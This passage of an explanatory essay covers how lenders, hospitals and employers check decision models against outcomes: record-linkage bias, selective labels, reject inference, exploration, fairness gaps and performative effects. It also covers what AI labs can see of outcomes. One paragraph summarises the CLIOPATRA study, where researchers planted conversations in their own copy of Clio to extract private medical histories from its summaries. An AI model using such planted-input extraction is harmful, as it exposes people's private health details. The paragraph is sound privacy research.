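The organisation sees only the first row, so it reports a harm rate of 3.4%, about a third too low. Its overall linkage rate is 88.5%, which would not worry most reviewers. In general, if h is the true harm rate, a the share of harmed people it links and b the share of unharmed people it links, then

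measured rate = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

When a and b are equal they cancel out, and the measured rate is correct. An organisation that linked only 60% of people in each group would therefore get a better estimate than this one, though from fewer cases.

Better matching can also make decisions look worse. If the organisation raised its linkage rate for harmed people from 60% to 80%, the measured harm rate would rise from 3.4% to 4.5% even though no more people had been harmed.

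Without more information, the organisation knows only that the true rate is between 3.0%, if none of the 1,150 missing people were harmed, and 14.5%, if all of them were. A better approach is to pick 100 of the missing people at random and try hard to trace them, by phone or letter if necessary. If 17 of them had been harmed, the estimate for all 1,150 would be about 196, and the overall rate would be 5.0%. With a sample this small, the margin of error would run from about 4.1% to 5.8%, but even the low end is above the original figure.

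Statisticians can also give extra weight to linked people who resemble the missing ones in age, score or neighbourhood. This works only if those features explain who went missing. If the harm itself made people go missing, as when borrowers lose their homes and can't be traced, the weighting fails because linked borrowers with similar applications may have kept theirs.

Registers that contain only bad events need particular care. A hospital that looks for its patients in a death register finds no entry for those who are alive, so it tends to count every patient it can't match as a survivor, even if some have died. In the example above, this would mean dividing the 300 linked cases by all 10,000 people, which gives a rate of 3.0%.

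False links can make a model look worse at telling high-risk and low-risk groups apart than it is. Suppose 10% of links attach the outcome of a random person from a population in which 5% come to harm. A high-risk group with a true harm rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of 18.5%, and a low-risk group with a true rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 2.3%.

### Who holds the data in each field

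No single organisation usually holds the whole chain. The typical division is as follows:

| Field | Holder | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Lender | Application, model score, decision, payments | Events after it sells the debt |
| Loans | Credit bureau | Debts and missed payments that lenders report | The lender's own score and reasons |
| Loans | Debt collector | Payments and contact after default | How the lender decided |
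| Medicine | Hospital record | Alerts, tests, treatment, return visits | Care at other hospitals |
| Medicine | Insurer | Bills from every provider it pays | Alerts, and care after a change of insurer |
| Medicine | Death registry | Date and cause of death | Everything about the treatment |
| Hiring | Vendor | Scores and rankings | Whom the employer hired |
| Hiring | Applicant system | Interviews, offers and rejections | How people did in the job |
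| Hiring | Payroll | Start date, pay, leaving date | Scores, and anyone the employer rejected |

The link between a model's output and the outcome is most direct in lending, because the lender holds both the score and the payment records until it sells the debt. It needs credit bureau data to find out whether a borrower who repaid in full did so by falling behind on other debts. The lender's records often omit the borrower's race, so analysts have to infer it.

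A hospital can follow a patient only while the patient keeps coming back. If a discharged patient is readmitted to a different hospital, the discharge looks successful in the first hospital's records. The insurer would have the bill for the second stay but no record of the first hospital's model alert.

In hiring, the employer could often link the model's output to later outcomes itself, but its applicant system may identify people by email address while its payroll system uses employee numbers. The warehouse company from the earlier example can see which recruits left early, but the vendor that sold it the model cannot unless the company shares that information.

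Credit scoring shows that reporting outcomes back to model developers can become routine. Credit bureaus sell scores and reports to lenders, lenders tell the bureaus which borrowers repaid, and score developers use the repayment data to build and check later versions. The arrangement has lasted because every lender that contributes also wants to see the other lenders' data. It reduces privacy, since the bureaus hold detailed files on most adults in countries such as the United States. Hiring vendors have no comparable shared file of outcomes.

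### What an AI lab can see

The labs that develop general-purpose models have even less information about outcomes. Suppose a hiring vendor builds its product on a lab's model. For each applicant, the vendor's software sends a CV, a job description and instructions through the lab's API, and the model returns a score. The lab never receives the cut-off score, the recruiter's decision or the payroll data. If a recruiter consults a chatbot directly, the lab's systems may hold more of the reasoning, but the conversation usually ends before anyone is hired.

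The text of an API call also disappears quickly. OpenAI normally keeps its API logs for up to 30 days, mainly to detect abuse, so the log of a model's advice on a two-year loan would expire with about 23 months of the loan left. Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs altogether through an option called Zero Data Retention, while some API features store content until the customer deletes it.

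Business terms limit what the lab may do with the text in the meantime. OpenAI (2026) promises business customers that they own their inputs and outputs and that it will not train models on them by default. A customer can still choose to send outcomes back, but several parties may have to agree first, because a hospital has duties to its patients and its vendor has made promises to the hospital. According to a source that Rao and colleagues quote, activity logs may hold personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which they also quote, found that developers do not know how their models are being used unless a deployer collects that information and shares it.

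As of 2026, public examples of a deployer sending outcomes back to an AI lab are hard to find. The closest parallel in medicine is the Assess-AI registry, but its data go to a professional body and do not show how patients fared.

A vendor or lab could ask for totals instead of individual records. A lender could do the matching itself and report, for example, that of 2,000 borrowers to whom version 4.2 gave a default risk between 5% and 10%, 260 defaulted within two years. That is 13%, so the vendor would learn that this version underestimates risk in that band without receiving any names. But the vendor would have to trust the lender's matching, and a lender in a dispute with its vendor might send figures selectively.

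### What usage analysis shows

Labs have built tools that study how people use their models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best documented of them, from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
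2. Software groups similar answers together and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. Another model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A final check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.

Clio shows analysts the summaries and the counts. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final groups. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. Anthropic has used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam.

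Clio's published results leave out business accounts and API customers, which would include most lending, medical and hiring products. Anthropic also could not use Clio to examine one lender's traffic without breaking its promise, in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, never to analyse the behaviour of a specific individual or customer.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The Stanford team found that in over half of its conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance,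 especially on legal or financial questions. It would be valuable to know how those matters turned out.

The tool cannot show what later happened to a person because of its privacy standard. Anthropic's *Appendix* to the same report (2026) requires that nobody be able to match the released data to other information about the same person, which rules out record linkage. Each study also draws a fresh sample, so researchers cannot follow one user over time. Because the tool drops small groups, a serious harm that affected only a handful of people would probably not appear in the results.

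Counts of apparent harm can also be too high. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. Nobody can read the original conversations to correct its answers. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

METR's study of how much time Claude saves programmers relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take. To check such estimates, the researchers compared them with completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. Labs could test other judgments made from transcripts in the same way, wherever a small set of real outcomes exists.

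Anthropic analyses API traffic in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to judge from each anonymised transcript how successful it had been. But a CV summary can seem successful and still leave out the applicant's most relevant job. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions" and reported the first results from a new survey about how people think AI is changing their work. Such a survey may show how a loan officer feels about using Claude, but it is a poor way to find the applicants the officer turned down.

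OpenAI's published figures have similar limits. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) covers the consumer product, and *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. *Enterprise signals* (OpenAI, 2026) does cover companies. OpenAI says the number of people in recruiting who used its Codex agent each week grew 41-fold between February and June 2026. That is a strong sign that AI agents are entering hiring work, but the figures measure users, messages and volume of text, not interviews or hires.

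### The labs' rules for high-stakes decisions

Labs rely on rules about how customers make decisions rather than on outcome data. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets special requirements for customers who use its models for purposes such as recommending whether to approve a loan, ranking job candidates, diagnosing a patient or setting priority on a waiting list. A qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI played a part, though it need not name the model. These requirements are broader than they were under the August 2025 update, which applied them only to consumer-facing uses and exempted dealings between businesses.

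The current policy lets customers skip human review for some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or admitting someone to a care programme. Loan approvals and job offers are not among the listed exceptions. The policy's requirements also do not cover internal summaries and analysis produced before the final recommendation. They might not apply when a recruiter reads only Claude's summary of each CV, even though an omission in the summary could decide who gets an interview.

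OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas including employment, credit and medicine. Neither lab lists any duty to keep records of decisions, track what happened to the people affected or report it back, although the law may impose such duties on the deployer.

The labs would also struggle to verify how carefully people review the model's recommendations. An API call looks much the same whether a loan officer later spends ten minutes on the recommendation or accepts it in two seconds. The deployer could tell the difference by checking its own records for how often reviewers overrule the model and whether the cases they change turn out better.

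### The privacy objection and the replies to it

Linkage also creates serious privacy problems. A file that joins loan refusals to hospital visits, or hiring scores to later earnings, reveals more than either source does alone. The people in it gave their details to apply for a loan or a job, and most would not expect anyone to follow them for years afterwards. The file's owner may find other uses for it, and it would be more valuable to a thief than the separate records. Hiring is the hardest case to defend, because an employer would have to find out where its rejected applicants work now to learn how they fared.

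Removing names from a decision record is not enough to prevent identification, because the record still needs timestamps and details of what the system did. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that this information could help outsiders identify the system's users.

One way to protect privacy when linking records is to have a trusted intermediary match them. The lender sends it each borrower's name, birth date and a random code, but no financial data. The credit bureau sends the same kind of list with its own codes. The intermediary works out which codes refer to the same person and passes on only the list of matched codes. An analyst then receives the scores from the lender and the missed payments from the bureau, joined by code, and never sees a name. The SAIL Databank in Wales, which holds linked health records for research, has long separated identities from medical details in this way.

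Linking records through an intermediary costs money and causes delay, since each organisation needs a contract and somebody has to run the intermediary. It can also be less accurate, because organisations sometimes scramble names into fixed codes to avoid sharing them even with the intermediary. Under the simplest method, "Smith" and "Smyth" become completely different codes, so one typing error can break the match, and a clerk can no longer examine doubtful pairs. Methods that tolerate small differences leak a little more about the original names. Asking each person for consent respects their wishes most directly, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so harmed people may again be missing from the data.

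The other reply is to release only aggregate figures, such as counts and averages, but these can still reveal information about individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the publisher suppresses the last category, anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

Written summaries may leak more. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on a mixture of public conversations and invented medical ones, and added conversations designed to make it reveal private details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented medical chats, and the histories they extracted with confidence were almost always right.

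Anthropic told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned an audit from a team at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks on the data from the 2026 pilot and could not identify any user. Anthropic thinks an attack with planted conversations is possible but too difficult to be worth the reward, because the planted text would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that admitting outside researchers and publishing the summaries give more people the means and the motive to try.

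The attack would probably be hard in practice, as Anthropic says, and it caught a smaller share of chats as the researchers enlarged the sample. But the auditors simulated an outsider who had only the published data, so their result is weak evidence about an attacker who can also plant conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues would prefer a mathematical guarantee. The best known is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they hardly depend on any one person. For any possible result,

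P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Tamkin and colleagues chose not to rely on such guarantees because they are difficult to apply to written summaries. They are much easier to apply to counts. With ε = 0.1, a common method adds noise that typically moves a count by about 14 in either direction. The organisation in the earlier example could publish its 300 linked cases of harm this way and lose little. If a small clinic or a minority group accounted for six of those cases, the noise would swamp them.

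## Outcomes nobody sees because the person was turned down

A lender cannot check whether it was right to refuse someone, because that person has no loan to repay. An organisation that fails to match a borrower's records can sometimes recover the outcome with a phone call, but a refused applicant has no outcome to recover. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where the organisation sees outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

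Let X be what the lender knows about an applicant, let D be 1 if it approves the loan and 0 if it refuses, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would default on the loan. The lender sees Y only when D = 1. Its records therefore give P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the default rate among approved applicants with data X. To judge its model, it needs the rate among everyone with that data:

P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

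The lender can estimate every term on the right except the last. More records of the same kind don't help to estimate that term, because the people with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017, *The Selective Labels Problem*).

The lender's two kinds of mistake leave very different evidence. If it approves someone who defaults, it loses money and has a record of the loss. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, nothing in its accounts changes. Suppose a model wrongly treats freelance musicians as bad risks and the lender refuses them all. No musician's repayments ever reach the training data, so the next model has no reason to treat them differently. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme toy case, in which the decision-maker accepts only one type of person and sees only good outcomes, whatever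 is true of everyone else. (A refusal can also change a person's finances, but the label would be missing even if it didn't.)

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other areas where researchers have found the problem, including laboratory testing, diagnosis and hiring. In a hospital, the decision to order a test often determines whether anyone sees the outcome, as loan approval does in lending. An untested patient has no result, and some datasets count the patient as healthy, as happened with unrecognised sepsis in the Boston study.

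### What the 2012 LendingClub data leave open

LendingClub, a US online lender, has published data on refused applications as well as loans. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications from 2012. LendingClub had funded 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans (16.2%) ended in default. It had refused the other 337,277, so the data can't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

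If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants would be 8,644 out of 390,644, or 2.2%. If all of them would have defaulted, it would be 345,921 out of 390,644, or 88.6%. Without some assumption about the refused applicants, any rate between those figures is consistent with the data. The range is 86.3 percentage points wide because LendingClub refused that share of applicants, so ten times as many applications would not narrow it if the refusal rate stayed the same.

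Nobody believes that 88.6% of applicants would have defaulted, so the practical question is how much to assume. Mansouri sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how different refused applicants can be from funded ones with the same data. If p₁ is the default rate among the funded and p₀ the rate among the refused, then

1/Γ ≤ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ÷ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as funded applicants with the same data. With Γ = 2, if 16.2% of the funded applicants defaulted, the rate among the refused applicants could be anywhere from 8.8% to 27.9%. The loan records cannot show which Γ is right, so somebody has to justify the choice from other knowledge.

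Mansouri uses this limit to bound a model's worst errors, measured as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over the 5% of applicants for whom it is largest. Given Γ, the method produces an interval that contains this average for the whole population with a chosen level of confidence. If the top of the interval is below a lender's limit, the method certifies that the model meets it. The guarantee also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval (overlap), and that there are trustworthy bounds on the errors in the statistical estimates behind the interval.

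The LendingClub data fail the overlap condition badly. The company's minimum credit score was 660, and 180,903 of the applicants, or 46%, had recorded scores below that. It funded none of them. Mansouri therefore had to extend a model of funded loans to people unlike any funded borrower, and presents the results as estimates that depend on that model, without the guarantee. Lower figures are better:

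| Model | Funded loans only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, defaults counted double | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |

On funded loans, the first model looks much better than the other two. Across all applicants with Γ = 1, it is the worst of the three. With Γ = 2, gradient boosting is still ahead, but the intervals for the other two overlap, so we cannot tell which of them is better. I trust the reversal more than the exact numbers, because so much of the estimate is extrapolation. It would also be strange to use this measure alone, since a forecast of 50% for every applicant would score 0.250, better than all three models, but would be useless for deciding who gets a loan.

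### Filling in the missing outcomes

Credit analysts have long used a method called reject inference to fill in missing outcomes. In the version that Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova describe in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), the analyst fits a model to approved borrowers, uses it to predict how refused applicants would have fared, and treats the predictions as if they were actual outcomes. The lender can then evaluate or retrain its model on everyone who applied.

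Reject inference assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same data carry the same risk, which is the Γ = 1 case. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer phones each of them, approves 600 and refuses 400 who sounded evasive about their income. Of the 600, 30 default, which is 5%. Reject inference assigns the same 5% to the refused and predicts 50 defaults among all 1,000. If the officer's suspicions were justified and 15% of the refused would have defaulted, the true figure is 90. If the officer was only put off by an accent, 50 may be about right, but the files don't show which explanation is correct.

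Mansouri's tests on loans with known outcomes show how the assumption can mislead. In each of 20 trials, Mansouri hid the outcomes of about 55% of funded loans, chosen so that the hidden loans had three times the odds of default of visible loans with the same data. Assuming equal odds gave a confident ranking in all 120 comparisons between models, but 16 of the rankings were wrong. Allowing for a threefold difference gave no wrong rankings but left 83 comparisons undecided.

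Reject inference can fail even when the officer knows nothing beyond the file. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often do not work in this setting. One reason is that reweighting cannot supply evidence about people missing from the sample. In the LendingClub data, for example, reweighting borrowers with scores above 660 does not show how people with scores of 580 would repay. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. This adds information if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the added data will reflect it.

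Lenders can sometimes find out from a credit bureau whether a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This is a real outcome, but it is for a different loan, perhaps at a higher rate, and is available only for people whom another lender accepted.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Another remedy relies on differences in how often officials say yes. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the approach, often called contraction, and Kleinberg and colleagues applied it to New York bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). The missing outcome in that study is whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

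Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 40 default. The lenient one approves 800, of whom 88 default. The analyst uses the model to rank the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by risk and removes the riskiest 300. That leaves 500 loans, all with known outcomes. If 30 of these loans defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, with 6% defaulting instead of 8%.

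The comparison depends on random assignment, because otherwise the lenient officer may have had better applicants. It also assumes that the model would refuse the 200 people the lenient officer refused. If the model would have approved some of them, their outcomes are still missing. The method can therefore test whether a model would tighten a policy well, but it offers little help to a bank that wants to lend to people everyone has refused.

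Analysts sometimes extrapolate from officers' approval rates to estimate how many loans would default if every applicant were approved. If an officer who approves 50% of applicants has an 8% default rate, one who approves 65% has 9.5% and one who approves 80% has 11%, a straight line gives about 13% at full approval. But the last fifth of applicants may be much worse than the line implies, and no officer in the data approved enough applicants to check.

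Such studies also usually assume that officers agree about who is riskier and differ only in how much risk they accept. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) cites an argument that one standard form of this assumption implies that all judges are equally skilled, and proposes a weaker version that lets skill vary between types of judge. Equal skill may be unrealistic in lending too, since a loan officer may be strict because of inexperience.

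Real data can also be too sparse for contraction. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) applied the method to loans funded by crowds of investors, comparing listings within cells of similar borrowers. The researchers had to drop most of the cells, either because they held too few listings or because most or all of the crowds had declined to fund those listings. Dropping cells for the second reason removes the borrowers about whom least is known.

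*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) applies the same idea to training, because an applicant whom one officer refuses might have received a loan from another. A lender that replaces its officers with one model and one cut-off loses this evidence, though it may still learn something when it changes the cut-off. If the applicants in both months were similar, the warehouse recruiter who opened thirty applications one month and sixty the next has some evidence from the second month about the kind of applicant rejected in the first.

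### Approving a random few below the cut-off

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the model would refuse. Suppose a lender's model would refuse 10,000 applicants a year, and the lender picks 2% of them by lottery and gives them the loans they asked for. If 30 of these 200 borrowers default, the lender can estimate that 15% of the 10,000, or 1,500 people, would have defaulted if given loans, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This estimate needs no assumption about what the loan officer knew, because the borrowers were chosen at random.

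If 30 of the 200 borrowers in the lottery default, costing the lender $3,000 each, and the other 170 repay, earning it $400 each, the lender loses $22,000 overall. It may recover that loss from other customers through higher rates. The 30 who default are left with damaged credit records and calls from debt collectors, while the other 170 get a loan they would otherwise have been refused. A lender that believes an applicant cannot afford the loan may not be legally allowed to include that person in the lottery.

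A lender that approves some applicants it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay, can reduce the cost by choosing only people just below the cut-off. Losses are probably smallest there, and the results would help it decide whether to move the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about people far below. It could also choose the applicants from whose outcomes it would learn most. In Mansouri's experiments with hidden loan outcomes, revealing about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the method picked the most informative cases, compared with 16% when cases were picked at random. Those outcomes already existed, but a lender has to make the loan before it can see a refused applicant's outcome, and Mansouri warns that the method does not cover that step.

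In medicine, exploration is usually acceptable only when it adds care. A hospital might offer an extra blood test to a random sample of patients whom its model rates as low-risk, although this would take laboratory time and cause some discomfort and false alarms. It could not withhold treatment at random from high-risk patients without a proper trial and their consent. Employers face a milder version of the problem. An extra interview takes staff time, and if the number of interviews is fixed, each exploratory one also takes a place from an applicant with a higher score, who will probably never find out.

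### Exploration in hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a hiring model designed to seek out applicants it had little data on. They used 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, and about a tenth of those interviewed took a job there. The outcome studied was whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, so it was missing for everyone rejected on their CV.

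The researchers trained two models on the interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017, then let each choose among the 39,947 who applied in 2018 and early 2019. Each picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants. The ordinary model picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model used

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × exploration bonus

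where the bonus is larger for applicants whose backgrounds are rare in the training data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. If the second term adds 3 points for one with a common background and 12 for one with an unusual background, their scores are 23 and 32, and the second gets the interview. As more outcomes arrive for people like that, the bonus shrinks.

| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
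|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The ordinary model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Both models appear far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The exploring model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, a burden that would fall on the company and its interviewers.

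The 32% and 27% are estimates, because many of the people the models selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways. They first looked only at people who were interviewed, and found that the recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired. When the ordinary model and a simulation of the recruiters disagreed, the company hired 17–20% of the applicants the model rated higher and 5–8% of those the simulation rated higher.

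The researchers then gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the models chose, which produced the figures in the table. This method has the same weakness as reject inference, because recruiters might have noticed something that was missing from the data. The assumption that they didn't is more believable here than it would be for a loan officer who can phone applicants, since these recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't.

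Finally, the study compared lenient and strict recruiters, to whom the company had in effect assigned applicants at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency selected 50% more applicants for interview than one at the 25th. The applicants strict recruiters selected did no better at interview, which is evidence against recruiters having a hidden talent for spotting good candidates. Among borderline applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired.

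Together, the three persuade me that this company's CV screening was poor, but they are weaker evidence of how an exploring model would perform in use. Li and colleagues could add an outcome to the training data only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person. In their example, the model selects 50 theatre graduates for interview, but recruiters interviewed only five of them. If those five were unusually good in ways the data didn't capture, the model would then overestimate the other 45.

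The outcome is also the company's own judgment, so if biased interviewers turn an applicant down, that applicant counts as a bad choice. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. The available ratings and promotions gave no sign that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers. Li and colleagues also note that the gain in diversity would not last if the extra applicants turned out to be weaker, because the bonus fades.

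The main exploring model used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could be unlawful in hiring. Without those inputs, 14% of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic. That was still higher than the recruiters' share, but much of the gain went to Asian applicants instead.

### When group gaps come only from accepted people

Selective labels also distort checks for unfair treatment. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that a gap of zero between the accepted members of two groups does not imply a gap of zero between the whole groups. Equality of opportunity, a common measure, compares the share of each group's good payers whom the lender approves. Among people the lender has approved, that share is 100% in every group, so the gap is always zero and the measure cannot detect unfair treatment.

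An invented example shows how large the hidden gap can be:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay if approved (unknown to the lender) | 720 | 720 |
| Approved | 700 | 200 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 180 |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of good payers approved | 87.5% | 25% |

A lender might approve 70% of one group and 20% of another, and find that borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. It can see the difference in approval rates without any outcome data, but it could attribute that difference to creditworthiness. Its own data could not disprove this, because they don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Tests of loan pricing are limited in a similar way, because only funded loans have a price.

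Filling in the missing outcomes can create a gap that does not exist. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, when comparing the share of each group who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

where r is the share of a group the lender refused and e is the average error in the outcomes it filled in for them. In the example, 30% of refused applicants in Group 1 would have repaid, and 67.5% in Group 2. If the lender assumes 30% for both, e₁ is zero and e₂ is −0.375. With r₂ at 0.8, the measured gap is 30 percentage points, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. The group that the lender refuses most often is also the one where its guesses do the most damage.

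Valdrighi and colleagues tested a remedy called SELLF in a simulated lending market, with starting credit scores based on real data. SELLF predicts the missing outcomes and deliberately approves more uncertain applicants, so that accepted and refused people resemble each other more. It left a true gap in equality of opportunity of 0.03, compared with 0.38 for an algorithm that ignored fairness and 0.30 to 0.41 for three that measured fairness only on accepted applicants. Starting with funds of 1,000, the lender averaged 1,246 with SELLF and about 1,630 with the other algorithms, so its average gain was about 60% smaller with SELLF.

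SELLF did less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the gap was 0.12 and no method reached the target of 0.05. Its guarantees also require that every kind of refused applicant had some chance of acceptance, the same overlap condition that the LendingClub data do not meet. A variant that refused anyone it gave less than a 25% chance of approval still reduced the lending gap to 0.05, which is encouraging for lenders that cannot approve just anyone. But the algorithm made hundreds of thousands of simulated decisions while it learned, and Valdrighi and colleagues accept that training it on real people may be infeasible where the stakes are high.

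## How acting on a prediction changes the outcome it is checked against

An organisation that sees every outcome can still misjudge its model, because acting on a prediction may change the outcome. Suppose a hospital's alert flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 1,000 and prevent deterioration in half of those 300. Only 150 flagged patients then deteriorate, so the alert's measured precision is 15%. It would have been 30% if the treatment had had no effect.

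Researchers call a change like this, caused by acting on the prediction, a performative effect. It distorts some measures more than others. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients, and 100 of the 9,000 without an alert deteriorate. The alert's true sensitivity is 300 out of 400, or 75%, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 150 out of 250, or 60%. The share of patients without an alert who stay well is 98.9% either way, because the alert did not change their care.

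Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the problem using real hospital records and a published model. They simulated extra treatment for some of the patients the model flagged by changing a share of the bad outcomes to good ones. As treatment became more common and more effective, the AUC dropped significantly, even though the model's scores stayed the same. A hospital that concluded from the drop that the model had got worse might replace a model that was saving lives.

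Retraining on the altered records can undo the benefit. In the example, a new model would give patients like these a 15% risk. If the hospital treats only people above 20%, the new model no longer flags them, staff stop treating them, and 300 deteriorate again. The next round of retraining puts their risk back at 30% and the alerts return. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that developers derived the predictions from patients whose treatment no model had influenced, and that treating high-risk patients effectively makes those predictions out of date.

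### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. A model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw care, the patient dies, and the records show a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

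With some invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Patients | Alive at six months when all were treated | Alive at six months under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment from patients the model had ranked as more likely to die leads to another 200 deaths within six months. The model's AUC goes up because these deaths widen the gap in death rates between those patients and the ones it had ranked as less likely to die.

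Employers can also make a prediction come true by acting on it. If a company shows managers each recruit's hiring score, the managers may give high scorers better training and more interesting work. Those recruits then perform better, and the score looks predictive even if it was assigned at random.

A change in AUC after launch is therefore impossible to interpret without knowing who got treatment before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means in a simple setting, where a model divides patients into two groups and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one:

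| Under the model, doctors treat | Before the model, they treated | A higher AUC means the change was | A lower AUC means the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

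The hospital alert belongs in the first row and the cancer centre in the last. Real hospitals seldom fit any row exactly, because doctors usually treated some patients before they had the model, and the AUC can also shift because the patients have changed. I would use the table mainly as a warning against assuming that a rise in AUC is good news.

Calibration is more sensitive to the change but no better at showing whether it helped or harmed patients. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% survived. The hospital alert predicted that 30% of patients would deteriorate, and 15% did. Both predicted rates were twice the observed rate, the first because using the model harmed patients and the second because using the alert helped them.

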